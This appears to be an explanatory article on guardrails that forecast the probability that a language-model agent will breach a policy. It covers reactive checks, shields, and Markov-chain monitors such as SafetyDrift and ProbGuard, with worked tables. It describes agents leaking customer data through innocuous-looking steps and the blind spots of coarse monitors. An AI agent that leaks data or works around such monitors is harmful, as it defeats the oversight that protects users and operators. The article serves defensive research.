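# Forecasting the probability that a language-model agent will violate a policy

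## What a violation forecast is and how it differs from an ordinary check

A violation forecast is an estimate, made while an AI agent is still working, of how likely the current run is to end in a breach of the agent's rules. Guardrails, the programs that watch an agent and can stop or redirect it, use these estimates to step in before a breach happens. Computer scientists first developed the idea for conventional software and for machines such as aircraft, and since 2025 they have applied it to agents built on large language models.

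A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result, and chooses the next action until the task ends. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, write the record of such a run as

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. This record is the trace of the run, and the part of it that exists at a given moment is a prefix. Traces can be short: the 357 that Dhodapkar and Pishori collected had between 2 and 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3. A policy is the set of rules about what the agent may not do or bring about, and a violation is an event or a state that breaks the policy.

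Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send the summary to an outside consultant. The policy forbids sending customers' personal data outside the company. The agent opens the customer records, which it needs for the task, and writes a summary to a working file. It then emails the file to the consultant as instructed, but the file still contains names and addresses. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a very similar case and call this pattern safety drift, in which every action seems safe in its immediate context but the trace as a whole breaks the policy.

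A guardrail monitoring this run can check whether the current action breaks a rule, check whether the steps so far have made a violation unavoidable, or estimate the probability of a violation from this point on.

### Checking the current action

Most guardrails for agents assess only the current state and action, so *SafePred* (2026), by Chen, Liao and colleagues, calls them reactive guardrails. A typical example is *AgentSpec* (2025), a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a triggering event (the agent starts a payment), a condition (the amount is above a limit) and an enforcement step (the user must confirm). *GuardAgent* (2024) uses a second agent to turn safety requests into checking code and run it. Such checks can work well on the cases they cover. GuardAgent was more than 98% accurate on a test of access to hospital records and more than 83% accurate on a test of web agents.

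In the customer example, a rule that flags every external email would catch the leak, but it would also flag every harmless message. A rule that scans outgoing files for personal data would work better, and with a good scanner it would stop this leak at the last step. So a reactive check can work against sequences of actions, provided the evidence is still visible when the agent attempts the harmful one.

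Chen and colleagues describe a harmful action that a reactive check would probably allow. An agent setting up a Python project changes the operating system's Python version to get the code running. This solves the immediate problem, but package managers and other services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. The harmless-looking change itself does the damage, so there is no later step to block. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) similarly argue that the behaviour of chat systems for therapy and schools can drift out of bounds over many turns while each reply remains acceptable.

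### Waiting for certainty

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules, defines exactly when a violation has become unavoidable. A prefix u of a run is bad for a rule if the full run uv breaks the rule for every possible continuation v. It is good if uv satisfies the rule for every v. For any other prefix, the monitor's verdict is "inconclusive" (Fischer, 2025, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*). The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a safety property as a rule for which every violating run has a finite bad prefix.

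"No customer data may leave the company" is a safety property in this sense. The prefix becomes bad when the agent sends the email containing customer names. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, because the agent could still delete the names, ask for permission or abandon the task. The check never raises a false alarm, but in this example its alarm comes too late to prevent the violation.

A shield can act before a violation occurs by overriding a controller's actions to enforce a rule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening if and only if the system would otherwise surely violate its specification. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a shield may instead require zero risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that a classical shield blocks any action that later leads to a bad state with positive probability, however small, and may therefore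 block most actions. If a company's mail server misdirected one internal message in a million, such a shield would not let an agent that had read the customer records send any internal mail. For most of what a working agent does, a violation is possible but not unavoidable, and a yes-or-no test cannot show how likely it is.

### Estimating the probability

A forecast assigns a number to the cases in between. For a prefix that does not yet contain a violation, it is

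P(violation within h steps | prefix)

where h, the horizon, is the number of future steps that the forecast covers. Written out, the quantity is a sum over every possible continuation c of h steps:

P(violation within h steps | prefix) = Σ P(c | prefix) × V(prefix, c)

V is 1 if the continuation c brings about a violation and 0 if it does not. The policy determines V but not P(c | prefix), which depends on what this agent tends to do next and on how its environment responds. A forecaster therefore needs a model of behaviour in addition to the rule and the prefix, which are all an ordinary monitor needs.

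A Markov chain is the simplest such model. It consists of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the next state. These depend only on the current state, so the chain ignores how the run got there. The customer example fits into three states, with invented probabilities:

```
   0.7               0.8                1.0
  +---+             +---+              +---+
  |   v             |   v              |   v
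 [CLEAN] --0.3--> [EXPOSED] --0.2--> [VIOLATED]
```

In CLEAN the agent has not read any customer data, and in EXPOSED it has read some but sent nothing. VIOLATED is an absorbing state, meaning the chain cannot leave it. Modellers usually treat violations this way because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. From EXPOSED, the run avoids a violation for h steps only if it stays in EXPOSED at every step, so the probability of a violation within h steps is 1 − 0.8^h. The probability from CLEAN is a sum over the steps at which the agent could first read the data.

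| Horizon (steps) | From CLEAN | From EXPOSED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Suppose a more careful agent nearly always removes the names first, so its probability of moving from EXPOSED to VIOLATED is 0.02 per step instead of 0.2. The five-step forecast from EXPOSED then falls from 0.67 to 0.10. This drop comes entirely from the agent's habits, since the prefix and the policy are unchanged.

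Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real agent, so every forecast describes a model and holds for the agent only as far as the model fits. Fischer argues that if a monitor's designer does not know which Markov chain governs the system, the probability that the current run will satisfy a rule is meaningful only on the assumption that the system was drawn at random from a set of candidates. Engineers design systems rather than draw them at random, so Fischer's monitor gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence level and not a probability of violation. Builders of agent guardrails have instead mostly fitted one model to past runs, or used a language model in its place, and acted on its predictions.

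A probability in a guardrail's output need not be a forecast at all. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper limits on the probability of a violation when the uncertainty comes from fallible parts, such as a detector that sometimes overlooks personal data. Their number concerns what is already in the file, whereas a forecast concerns what the agent will do with it. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, combine both kinds of uncertainty. In their example a landing aeroplane has noisy readings of a vehicle near the runway. For a fixed way of resolving the open choices in the model, the risk after a sequence of readings is

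risk = Σ P(state | readings) × r(state)

where r can be the probability of a crash within H steps from that state. The first factor covers doubt about the present, the second is the forecast, and the monitor takes the worst case over all ways of resolving the choices.

### Horizon, threshold and errors

The table above shows why a violation probability means little without its horizon. In a chain whose only absorbing state is the violation, the probability climbs towards 1 as the horizon grows. Dhodapkar and Pishori found this in their data, where every state led to a violation with probability 1.0 over an unlimited horizon. Because real agents finish and stop, but their chain has no state for a finished task, Dhodapkar and Pishori use limited horizons such as five steps. A chain with a second absorbing state for "task finished" can give informative probabilities even over an unlimited horizon.

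The word also has more than one use. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the risk at one particular later action, not the cumulative risk up to that action. A forecaster could do well on that test at step five and still misjudge the probability of a violation somewhere in the first five steps.

The threshold is the violation probability above which the guardrail intervenes. With a threshold of 0.5 and a horizon of five steps, the guardrail in the example raises no alarm in CLEAN (0.35) but raises one as soon as the agent has read the records (0.67). If the horizon is three steps, it raises no alarm in EXPOSED either, because the probability there is 0.49. Some systems instead set a minimum probability of staying safe. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduced a guardrail that its developers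 later renamed ProbGuard. In the version for the software-engineering conference ASE 2026, ProbGuard's threshold is a minimum of this kind, so a setting of 0.9 permits a violation probability of at most 0.1. When a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the model estimates a 0.86 probability of staying safe, the violation probability is 0.14 and ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

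A guardrail with a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can miss a run that ends in a violation, or it can raise an alarm in a run that would have ended without one. The false alarm rate is the share of runs without a violation in which an alarm goes off. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses or later warnings.

Even a perfect forecast produces errors of both kinds. If the probability of a violation within five steps in EXPOSED really is 0.67, about a third of the alarms there are for runs that would not have violated the policy in that time. Checking such a forecast requires the frequency of violations over many similar runs, because a single outcome is consistent with the forecast being either right or wrong.

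In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, 38 of 72 runs contained a violation. Their forecasting monitor raised an alarm in 36 of those (94.7%) and in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A keyword check that flagged risky tool calls caught 44.7% of the violations, with a false alarm rate of 55.9%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. Showing this judge the three most recent actions raised its detection rate only to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%, so some knowledge of the history did not make up for the lack of a forecasting model. The comparison favours the forecaster, however, because much the same rules about tools and files produced both the labels and the states that the monitor tracks. Those rules also cannot detect whether the agent had removed the sensitive text before it sent an email.

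### Origins

Runtime verification began to use probabilities partly because monitoring a program slows it down. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes a method that sometimes turns monitoring off and estimates what happened in the gaps with a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states can be inferred only from their outputs. A later method, summarised in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), uses the same kind of model to predict whether the possible continuations of a partial run will satisfy or break a rule, which is close to a violation forecast.

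Shielding developed in parallel in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) built shields from rules in temporal logic and noted that they need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) treated safety as a matter of degree, with a shield that blocks an action if it raises the probability of a violation by more than a set amount over the safest option. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* later showed that two actions that each pass this test can together push the probability of a violation in the whole run above the intended limit.

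The first guardrails for language-model agents made little use of this work. GuardAgent (June 2024) and AgentSpec (March 2025) both enforced rules on the current action. Pro2Guard applied probabilistic methods in August 2025, using a Markov chain learned from the agent's own runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore discusses it under probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of a violation from a formal model. SafetyDrift (2026) uses a Markov chain whose states are risk levels.

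Another group of guardrails from the same year uses world models, which predict how an action will change the environment. The first was SafePred, in February, which uses a language model to describe likely consequences in words. Zhao and colleagues also place SafeMCP, JANUS and SeerGuard in this group. Consulting a large model before every action takes a lot of computation, so *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of risk. Zhao and colleagues then tested the general approach with several current models and found that giving predictions more influence over an agent's decisions did not reliably make the agent safer.

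## Defining the violation and turning a trace into states

Two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely produce the same trace, because the wording of messages, the order of steps and the results of searches all vary. A forecaster will therefore almost never find an exact match for the current prefix in its records. To count how often similar runs end in a violation, it needs a description that many different prefixes share. This description, called the abstract state, is a short summary of the situation that replaces the full trace. The designer must also decide which states break the policy.

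Written rules have to be turned into precise conditions before a program can check them. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) expresses four requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure) as predicates over an agent's trace. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a given situation. The paper's tool is a reactive guardrail that uses these predicates to reject actions that do not comply. A forecaster also needs predicates that describe the situations before a violation, because that is when it makes its predictions.

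### Predicates taken from the rule

ProbGuard, the guardrail with a Markov chain learned from past runs, takes its predicates from the rule itself. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, write the policy as

AG ¬unsafe

in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures. A means "on every path" and G means "at every point along it", so the formula requires that the run never reach an unsafe state. An expert in the domain defines what "unsafe" means. ProbGuard extracts the predicates φ₁ to φₙ from that definition and describes a situation v by their truth values:

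s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v)), where each entry is 0 or 1

This technique is predicate abstraction, and n predicates give at most 2ⁿ states.

One of the rules that Wang and colleagues use says that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. As a formula it reads

AG ¬(stove_on ∧ ¬agent_in_kitchen ∧ elapsed ≥ T)

with T set to ten minutes. In the run below, the agent starts cooking and then goes to the porch to fetch a package.

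| Minute | Situation | Stove on | In kitchen | Time up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent enters the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent turns on the stove | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Agent leaves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | One minute outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | Nine minutes outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Ten minutes outside (unsafe) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three predicates allow eight combinations, but some cannot occur. If the clock measures time outside the kitchen and resets when the agent returns, the agent is never in the kitchen with the time up. That rules out (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and leaves six states. ProbGuard also excludes impossible transitions, using the designer's list of valid ones. With steps of one minute, the run cannot go directly from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), because the agent cannot leave the kitchen and be away for ten minutes in one step. In ProbGuard's driving example, a car that has collided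 cannot then reach its destination. Without these exclusions, impossible transitions would also get some probability, because ProbGuard gives every valid transition a small probability even if it never occurred in the recorded runs.

Turning the sentence into a formula also settles questions that the sentence leaves open, such as when the clock starts. An agent might spend half an hour in the garden and then switch on the stove remotely. If the clock starts when the agent leaves the kitchen, the agent is immediately in the unsafe state. If the clock starts when the stove is first unattended, the agent still has ten minutes. The same run can therefore count as a violation or as safe, depending on when the code starts the clock.

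The rows for minutes 6 and 14 have the same state because elapsed time is recorded only as a single yes-or-no value. ProbGuard's chain therefore gives the same violation probability one minute after the agent leaves and one minute before the deadline. Wang and colleagues introduce the example by noting that the danger grows the longer the stove is unattended, but these three predicates cannot represent this. The predicates also omit anything the rule does not mention, such as how far from the kitchen the agent's next task will take it.

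Some facts are hard to record as yes or no. A simulator records whether a stove is on, but an agent's guardrail may have to rely on a fallible detector to tell whether a document is sensitive. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that a high cut-off for such a detector lets harmful actions through and a low one blocks safe actions. They keep the detector's probability in the calculation instead of rounding it to 0 or 1.

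### Rules with deadlines

A traffic law may require a car to move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A snapshot of a stationary car at a green light does not show whether it has broken this rule, because the car may have been there for one second or for eleven. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) covers such cases by defining the event to forecast as a set of sequences. A predictive monitor then estimates the probability that the run produces one of them now or within the next k steps. To use a Markov chain, however, a designer has to turn the sequence into a state.

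Wang and colleagues do this with an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as each new observation arrives. Their rules have the form

G(trigger ⇒ F[0,K] response)

which means that whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow within K steps. The automaton starts in a state called idle. A trigger without a response moves it to wait(K), and each further step without a response lowers the count by one. A response at any point returns it to idle. If no response comes in wait(0), the automaton enters viol, an absorbing state. A single countdown is enough even if the trigger occurs again in the meantime, because a response that meets the earliest deadline also meets the later ones.

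The table shows a car that never moves, with K reduced to 2. The last column uses an illustrative probability of 0.2 that the car moves off at each step.

| Step | Light green, way clear | Automaton | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | idle | – |
| 1 | Yes | wait(2) | 0.8³ = 0.51 |
| 2 | Yes | wait(1) | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| 3 | Yes | wait(0) | 0.80 |
| 4 | Yes | viol | 1.00 |

The automaton runs alongside the Markov chain, and the forecaster uses pairs of states, one from each. "Never miss the deadline" then becomes "never reach viol", which has the same form as the stove rule. The forecast for the deadline rule rises as the deadline approaches, unlike the stove forecast. The stove rule could also be written as a deadline rule, with "stove on and agent outside" as the trigger and "agent back or stove off" as the response.

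The rise comes entirely from having fewer steps left. The chance of moving off at each step still comes from the original chain, so it stays the same throughout the countdown, even if real cars become more likely to move as time passes. Pairing also multiplies the number of states. An automaton for K = 100 has 103 states, so combining it with eight abstract states gives up to 824 pairs.

The automaton, as Wang and colleagues define it, also allows one more step than the formula. Under the formula with K = 2, a car that gets a green light at step 1 must move by step 3. The automaton reaches viol only at step 4, and it returns to idle if the car moves at that step. Wang and colleagues use steps of 0.1 seconds, so the extra step hardly affects a ten-second deadline. For their rule on emergency stops at a red light, which has K = 2, it would extend the deadline from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds if the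 software follows the definition.

### Risk levels for data leaks

SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) describes an agent's situation by a triple (d, t, r), with one value on each of three scales. The same scales apply to every task, whereas ProbGuard takes new predicates from each rule.

| Dimension | Values, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Data exposure (d) | none, public, internal, sensitive, credentials |
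| Tool escalation (t) | read-only, file write, code execution, network |
| Reversibility (r) | fully reversible, partially reversible, irreversible |

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. If the next action has the values (d′, t′, r′), the new state is

(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

Data exposure and tool escalation can therefore never fall. An agent that has read a password file counts as exposed to credentials for the rest of the run, even if it opens only public pages afterwards. The formula takes no such maximum for reversibility, so reversibility describes only the latest action, although Dhodapkar and Pishori's verbal definition covers the agent's cumulative actions.

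Twelve ordered rules then assign each triple one of five risk levels, with the first matching rule setting the level. The top two rules assign VIOLATED to any irreversible state that combines network use with sensitive data or credentials. Later rules assign CRITICAL to credentials with code execution, ELEVATED to credentials alone, and MILD to sensitive data alone. A triple that matches no rule is SAFE. Of the 60 triples, 27 are SAFE, 14 MILD, 10 ELEVATED, 7 CRITICAL and 2 VIOLATED.

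The customer-feedback run passes through the levels as follows, if the database search counts as internal data and the emails as sensitive.

| Action | d | t | r | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the customer database | internal | read-only | full | SAFE |
| Read emails with personal details | sensitive | read-only | full | MILD |
| Save the data to a working file | sensitive | file write | full | MILD |
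| Email the summary to an outsider | sensitive | network | irreversible | VIOLATED |

The run goes from MILD to VIOLATED without passing through ELEVATED or CRITICAL. The names rank situations by how serious they are, not by how close they are to a violation.

The maxima record what an agent has done but not in what order. Suppose an agent fetches a public web page, then reads a customer's file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. If the classifier marks the deletion as irreversible, the agent's state combines network use, sensitive data and an irreversible action, and the rules assign VIOLATED even though no data has left the company.

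Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled 85% of the steps using fixed rules about tool names and file sensitivity, and used a language model, Claude Haiku, for the rest. The classifier does not read emails, so an agent that removes every name and address before sending gets the same label as one that sends the raw records. All 100 traces for research and communication tasks contain a labelled violation, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that properly redacted emails may have inflated this figure. The classifier also assigns the same risk to every terminal command, whatever the command does.

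A more detailed record of the trace would help with some of these cases. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a guardrail that converts tool calls into typed events and tracks which file or object each call used. A state built from such events could show whether a redaction tool had processed the attached file. The monitor would still have to read the text to find out whether the redaction had worked, and Dhodapkar and Pishori expect that to take much more computation than their table lookup.

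### States learned from traces

An algorithm can also find the states. *ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhao and Liu who tested predictive guardrails) does this for groups of agents that solve problems by conversation. At each step, a frozen language model turns the conversation so far into a vector. ProMAS subtracts the previous step's vector to represent what the latest message changed, then passes the difference through a trained network. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the network's outputs into clusters, which become the states of a Markov chain.

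On the benchmark's machine-generated logs, ProMAS identified the exact step of the first mistake in 24.75% of cases when it used the differences between vectors as features, but in only 16.83% when it used the vectors themselves. With the differences, its accuracy over both of the benchmark's sets of logs was 22.97%, compared with 14.36% for random guessing. These mistakes are reasoning errors, not policy violations. To forecast violations with such states, a designer would still need labelled violations, because nothing in a cluster of vectors corresponds to an event such as customer data leaving the company.

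Another approach groups prefixes by what happened after them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, first sort an agent's steps into a small set of learned event types. They arrange the recorded runs in a tree, where runs with the same opening events share a branch, and merge two points u and v on the tree if their observed failure rates differ by no more than

√(½ ln(2/η)) × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v)

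Here n_u and n_v are the numbers of prefixes that end at each point, and η is 0.05. The events that follow must also lead to points with similar rates. The test allows a difference of up to 0.27 with 100 prefixes at each point and 0.09 with 1,000. A rare situation can therefore end up in the same state as a much safer one.

The labels here record whether a task failed, which is a poor substitute for recording whether the agent violated a policy. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a retail agent against five rules for its tools and found violations in 21 of them.

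### Testing the Markov assumption

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether the current risk level is enough to predict the next one, as a Markov chain assumes. They compared their first-order chain with models that also use earlier risk levels.

| Model | Information used | Accuracy in predicting the next level |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Current level | 75.3% |
| Second-order | Current and previous level | 81.6% |
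| Third-order | Current and two previous levels | 83.6% |

A chi-squared test rejected the first-order property, under which the next level depends only on the current one (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori still kept the first-order model, because they considered the gains from using earlier levels modest and because it needs only one lookup per step. Their second-order monitor had the same detection rate and false alarm rate as the original on the test runs.

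The gains from adding earlier levels look larger once it is clear what the first-order model predicts. In the transition probabilities that Dhodapkar and Pishori report, the most likely next level is always the current one, so the first-order model always predicts "no change" and is right roughly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level removes a quarter of the errors, and adding the previous two removes a third. These are the errors that matter, because a violation is itself a change of level. Added complexity is also a weak reason to reject the second-order model, since it only needs a table with 25 rows instead of 5. The identical detection results are better evidence for keeping the simple model, but they come from 72 runs at one operating threshold, and two models can raise the same alarms while assigning quite different probabilities.

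Some of the missing memory probably comes from merging 60 triples into five levels. MILD includes both an agent that has saved sensitive data to a file and an agent that has used the network and seen only internal data. If each then sends an email, the first moves to VIOLATED and the second stays in MILD. Dhodapkar and Pishori defend the Markov assumption by arguing that the triple already summarises the history, but their chain runs over the levels, which keep less of that history. Mixing different kinds of task may add to the problem, because earlier levels give some information about the kind of task. Their monitor reduces this effect by using a separate chain for each of four task categories.

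Accuracy in predicting the next state is also a poor guide to choosing the states, because coarser states are generally easier to predict. A model with only one state would always be right. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that removing data exposure from the triple raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.9%, but they kept it because the monitor needs it to distinguish running code on public data from running code with credentials.

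*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its method, TraceToChain, groups steps by features such as tool type and error code, fits a chain that ends in success or failure, and compares first- and second-order versions with

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the data under each model and k is its number of free parameters. A negative value means that the extra memory improves the fit by more than its added complexity costs, and TraceToChain then rejects the first-order chain. After a rejection, the designer should split the data, choose new features or use a richer model before relying on any probability. SafetyDrift's chain would probably fail this test. If its published log-likelihoods (−0.631 and −0.546) are averages over the 2,375 training transitions, and the full models have 20 and 100 free parameters, ΔAIC is about −244.

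TraceToChain also checks whether the chain reproduces the observed times to success. In 15 artificial data sets with second-order memory, this check never rejected the first-order chain, while the comparison of orders rejected it every time. A chain can therefore match the timing of runs and still be wrong about how the next state depends on earlier ones. All of these trials used artificial or controlled traces, so they do not show how often chains for real agents would pass.

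Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to ProbGuard's validity but report no test of it. They note that too coarse an abstraction can bias the transition probabilities, and that their statistical guarantees do not cover this error. Collecting more runs would not correct it, because the new runs would be mapped to the same coarse states.

One remedy is to learn states that include the relevant history. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the abstraction from recorded traces instead of using one written by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort raw steps into categories and then applies Alergia, an algorithm that can put situations that look the same at the moment into different states if agents tend to act differently afterwards. PrefixGuard adapts the same algorithm for its merging test.

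### When the state and the label share their rules

SafetyDrift's labels and forecasts are based on the same rules, so a mistake in the rules affects both in the same way, and comparing them cannot reveal it. Suppose an agent reads customer data, then redacts a summary and emails it. The monitor raises an alarm when the agent reads the data, and the rules label the run VIOLATED because of the email. The test therefore counts the alarm as a correct detection, although it was false. The rules can also miss a violation. If an agent saves customer names in a folder that outsiders can open, the rules register only a file write and assign MILD. The test then counts the run as safe and scores a monitor as correct if it raises no alarm.

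The effect could be large. If ten of the 36 violations that the monitor caught in testing were actually properly redacted emails, its false alarm rate would be 32% (14 of 44 safe runs) instead of 12% (4 of 34).

Sharing rules does less harm when the predicates directly describe what is forbidden. In ProbGuard's household example, the rule forbids leaving the stove unattended, and the simulator reports whether the stove is on and where the agent is. SafetyDrift's rules use a proxy for leaking data. They check whether the agent calls the email tool after reading sensitive data, which it can do without leaking any.

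Labels can also come from outside the monitor. Huang and colleagues take their labels from the benchmark's check of whether the task succeeded. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) uses signals inside the language model and features of the situation to predict whether an agent's next action will be risky, but computes the label from what happens in the environment. For SafetyDrift, people could read the emails and count the actual leaks, since only 186 of the 357 traces contain a labelled violation.

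## Learning a Markov chain and computing the probability of a violation

Once every trace is a sequence of abstract states, a designer can build a forecaster by counting how often each state follows each of the others, correcting the counts for transitions that are possible but never occurred, and then computing and storing the probability of reaching the violation from each state. During a run, the guardrail identifies the current state and looks up its probability.

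### Counting and smoothing

Suppose the recorded traces contain n_i transitions out of state i, and n_ij of them lead to state j. The simplest estimate of the probability of moving from i to j is the observed frequency, n_ij / n_i. In Wang and colleagues' chain for the stove rule, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on in the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%.

Observed frequencies are poor estimates for transitions that never occurred. Suppose an agent visited a state 20 times and never moved to the one unsafe state among its four valid successors. The estimated probability of that move is 0/20, so the chain gives a violation zero probability from there. Any state whose only route to the violation passes through this state also gets a forecast of zero. Twenty visits are too few to justify a zero, because even if the true probability were 10%, an agent would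 get through 20 visits without a violation about 12% of the time.

ProbGuard therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant a to the count of every valid transition:

P(i → j) = (n_ij + a) / (n_i + k_i a)

Here k_i is the number of valid successors of state i, and transitions the designer has ruled out keep a probability of zero. With a = 1, the unseen violation has a probability of (0 + 1) / (20 + 4) = 1/24, or 4.2%, per step. Over ten such steps, the probability of a violation is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, about 35%.

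The table varies the constant and the number of visits. The agent never violated the policy in any of these cases.

| Visits | a | Violation probability per step | Over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 4.2% | 35% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With 20 visits, the choice of a largely determines the forecast. Wang and colleagues set a = 1 because that is standard practice. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), the smoothed estimate has the lowest expected logarithmic loss of any predictor if the transition probabilities themselves come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter a. With a = 1, every combination of these probabilities is equally likely before any data arrive. An unsafe state that is one of four successors then has an expected probability of 25%, which falls to 4.2% after 20 visits that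 never lead to it. For a reasonably competent agent, 25% is a pessimistic starting point. The estimate also depends on how the designer divides the states. Splitting the unsafe state into two kinds of violation raises their combined probability from 4.2% to 2/25, or 8%, without any new evidence.

Smoothing causes more trouble when states change rarely. In the driving chains that Wang and colleagues learned, the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, and the probability of moving to another state is below 0.00001 per step. Suppose the true probability of a dangerous transition is 0.00001 and the traces contain 10,000 visits to the state before it. Adding one count raises the estimate to about 0.0001. At ten steps per second, the estimated probability of that transition within a minute is then 5.8%, while the true probability is 0.6%. For driving, Wang and colleagues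 therefore went back to plain frequencies and accepted that unseen transitions get a probability of zero.

### The probability of a violation within a few steps

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chain for SafetyDrift from 285 training traces containing 2,375 transitions. Each row below gives the probabilities of the next risk level.

| From | SAFE | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
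| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| MILD | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Let v_h(i) be the probability of a violation within h steps from level i. It is always 1 for VIOLATED, and for every other level v₀ is 0. The longer horizons follow one at a time from

v_h(i) = Σ P(i → j) × v_{h−1}(j)

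where the sum runs over all levels j. An agent in MILD can violate the policy immediately, stay in MILD and do so at the next step, or move to ELEVATED and do so from there. Its two-step probability is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Multiplying the matrix by itself h times gives the same numbers for all levels at once.

| From | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
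|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 26.7% |
| MILD | 13.0% | 23.5% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| ELEVATED | 7.0% | 13.5% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |
| CRITICAL | 7.0% | 13.5% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori report five-step probabilities of 46.3% from MILD and 29.5% from CRITICAL. Rounding in the published matrix explains the small differences. If the last entry in the CRITICAL row were 0.0675, for instance, it would round to 0.07 and give exactly 29.5%.

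Sampling error matters more than rounding. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of moving from CRITICAL to VIOLATED is 0.05 to 0.10 per step, so the five-step probability is between 23% and 41%. This range is probably too narrow, because the interval assumes that transitions are independent, but the traces come from only 40 tasks, each repeated 5 to 10 times, so many transitions are nearly identical.

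### Why MILD looks worse than CRITICAL

In this chain, a violation is more likely from MILD than from CRITICAL at every horizon, although CRITICAL is meant to be the more serious level. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the mix of tasks. MILD steps come disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a labelled violation, while CRITICAL steps come from all four task types.

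An invented example with two task types shows how such a reversal can arise:

| | MILD | CRITICAL |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability per step in communication tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Violation probability per step in administration tasks | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of steps at this level from communication tasks | 65% | 15% |
| Violation probability per step in the pooled data | 13% | 7% |

Within each task type, CRITICAL is twice as dangerous as MILD. Pooling the task types reverses the order because most CRITICAL steps come from the safer tasks.

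Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate matrix for each task type, with these results:

| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation | Violation probability within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from MILD, 96.9% from ELEVATED |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from every level |
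| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from every level |

The pooled forecast of about 46% from MILD is far too low for communication tasks and far too high for administration and debugging. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that within a task type, higher risk levels do go with higher violation probabilities.

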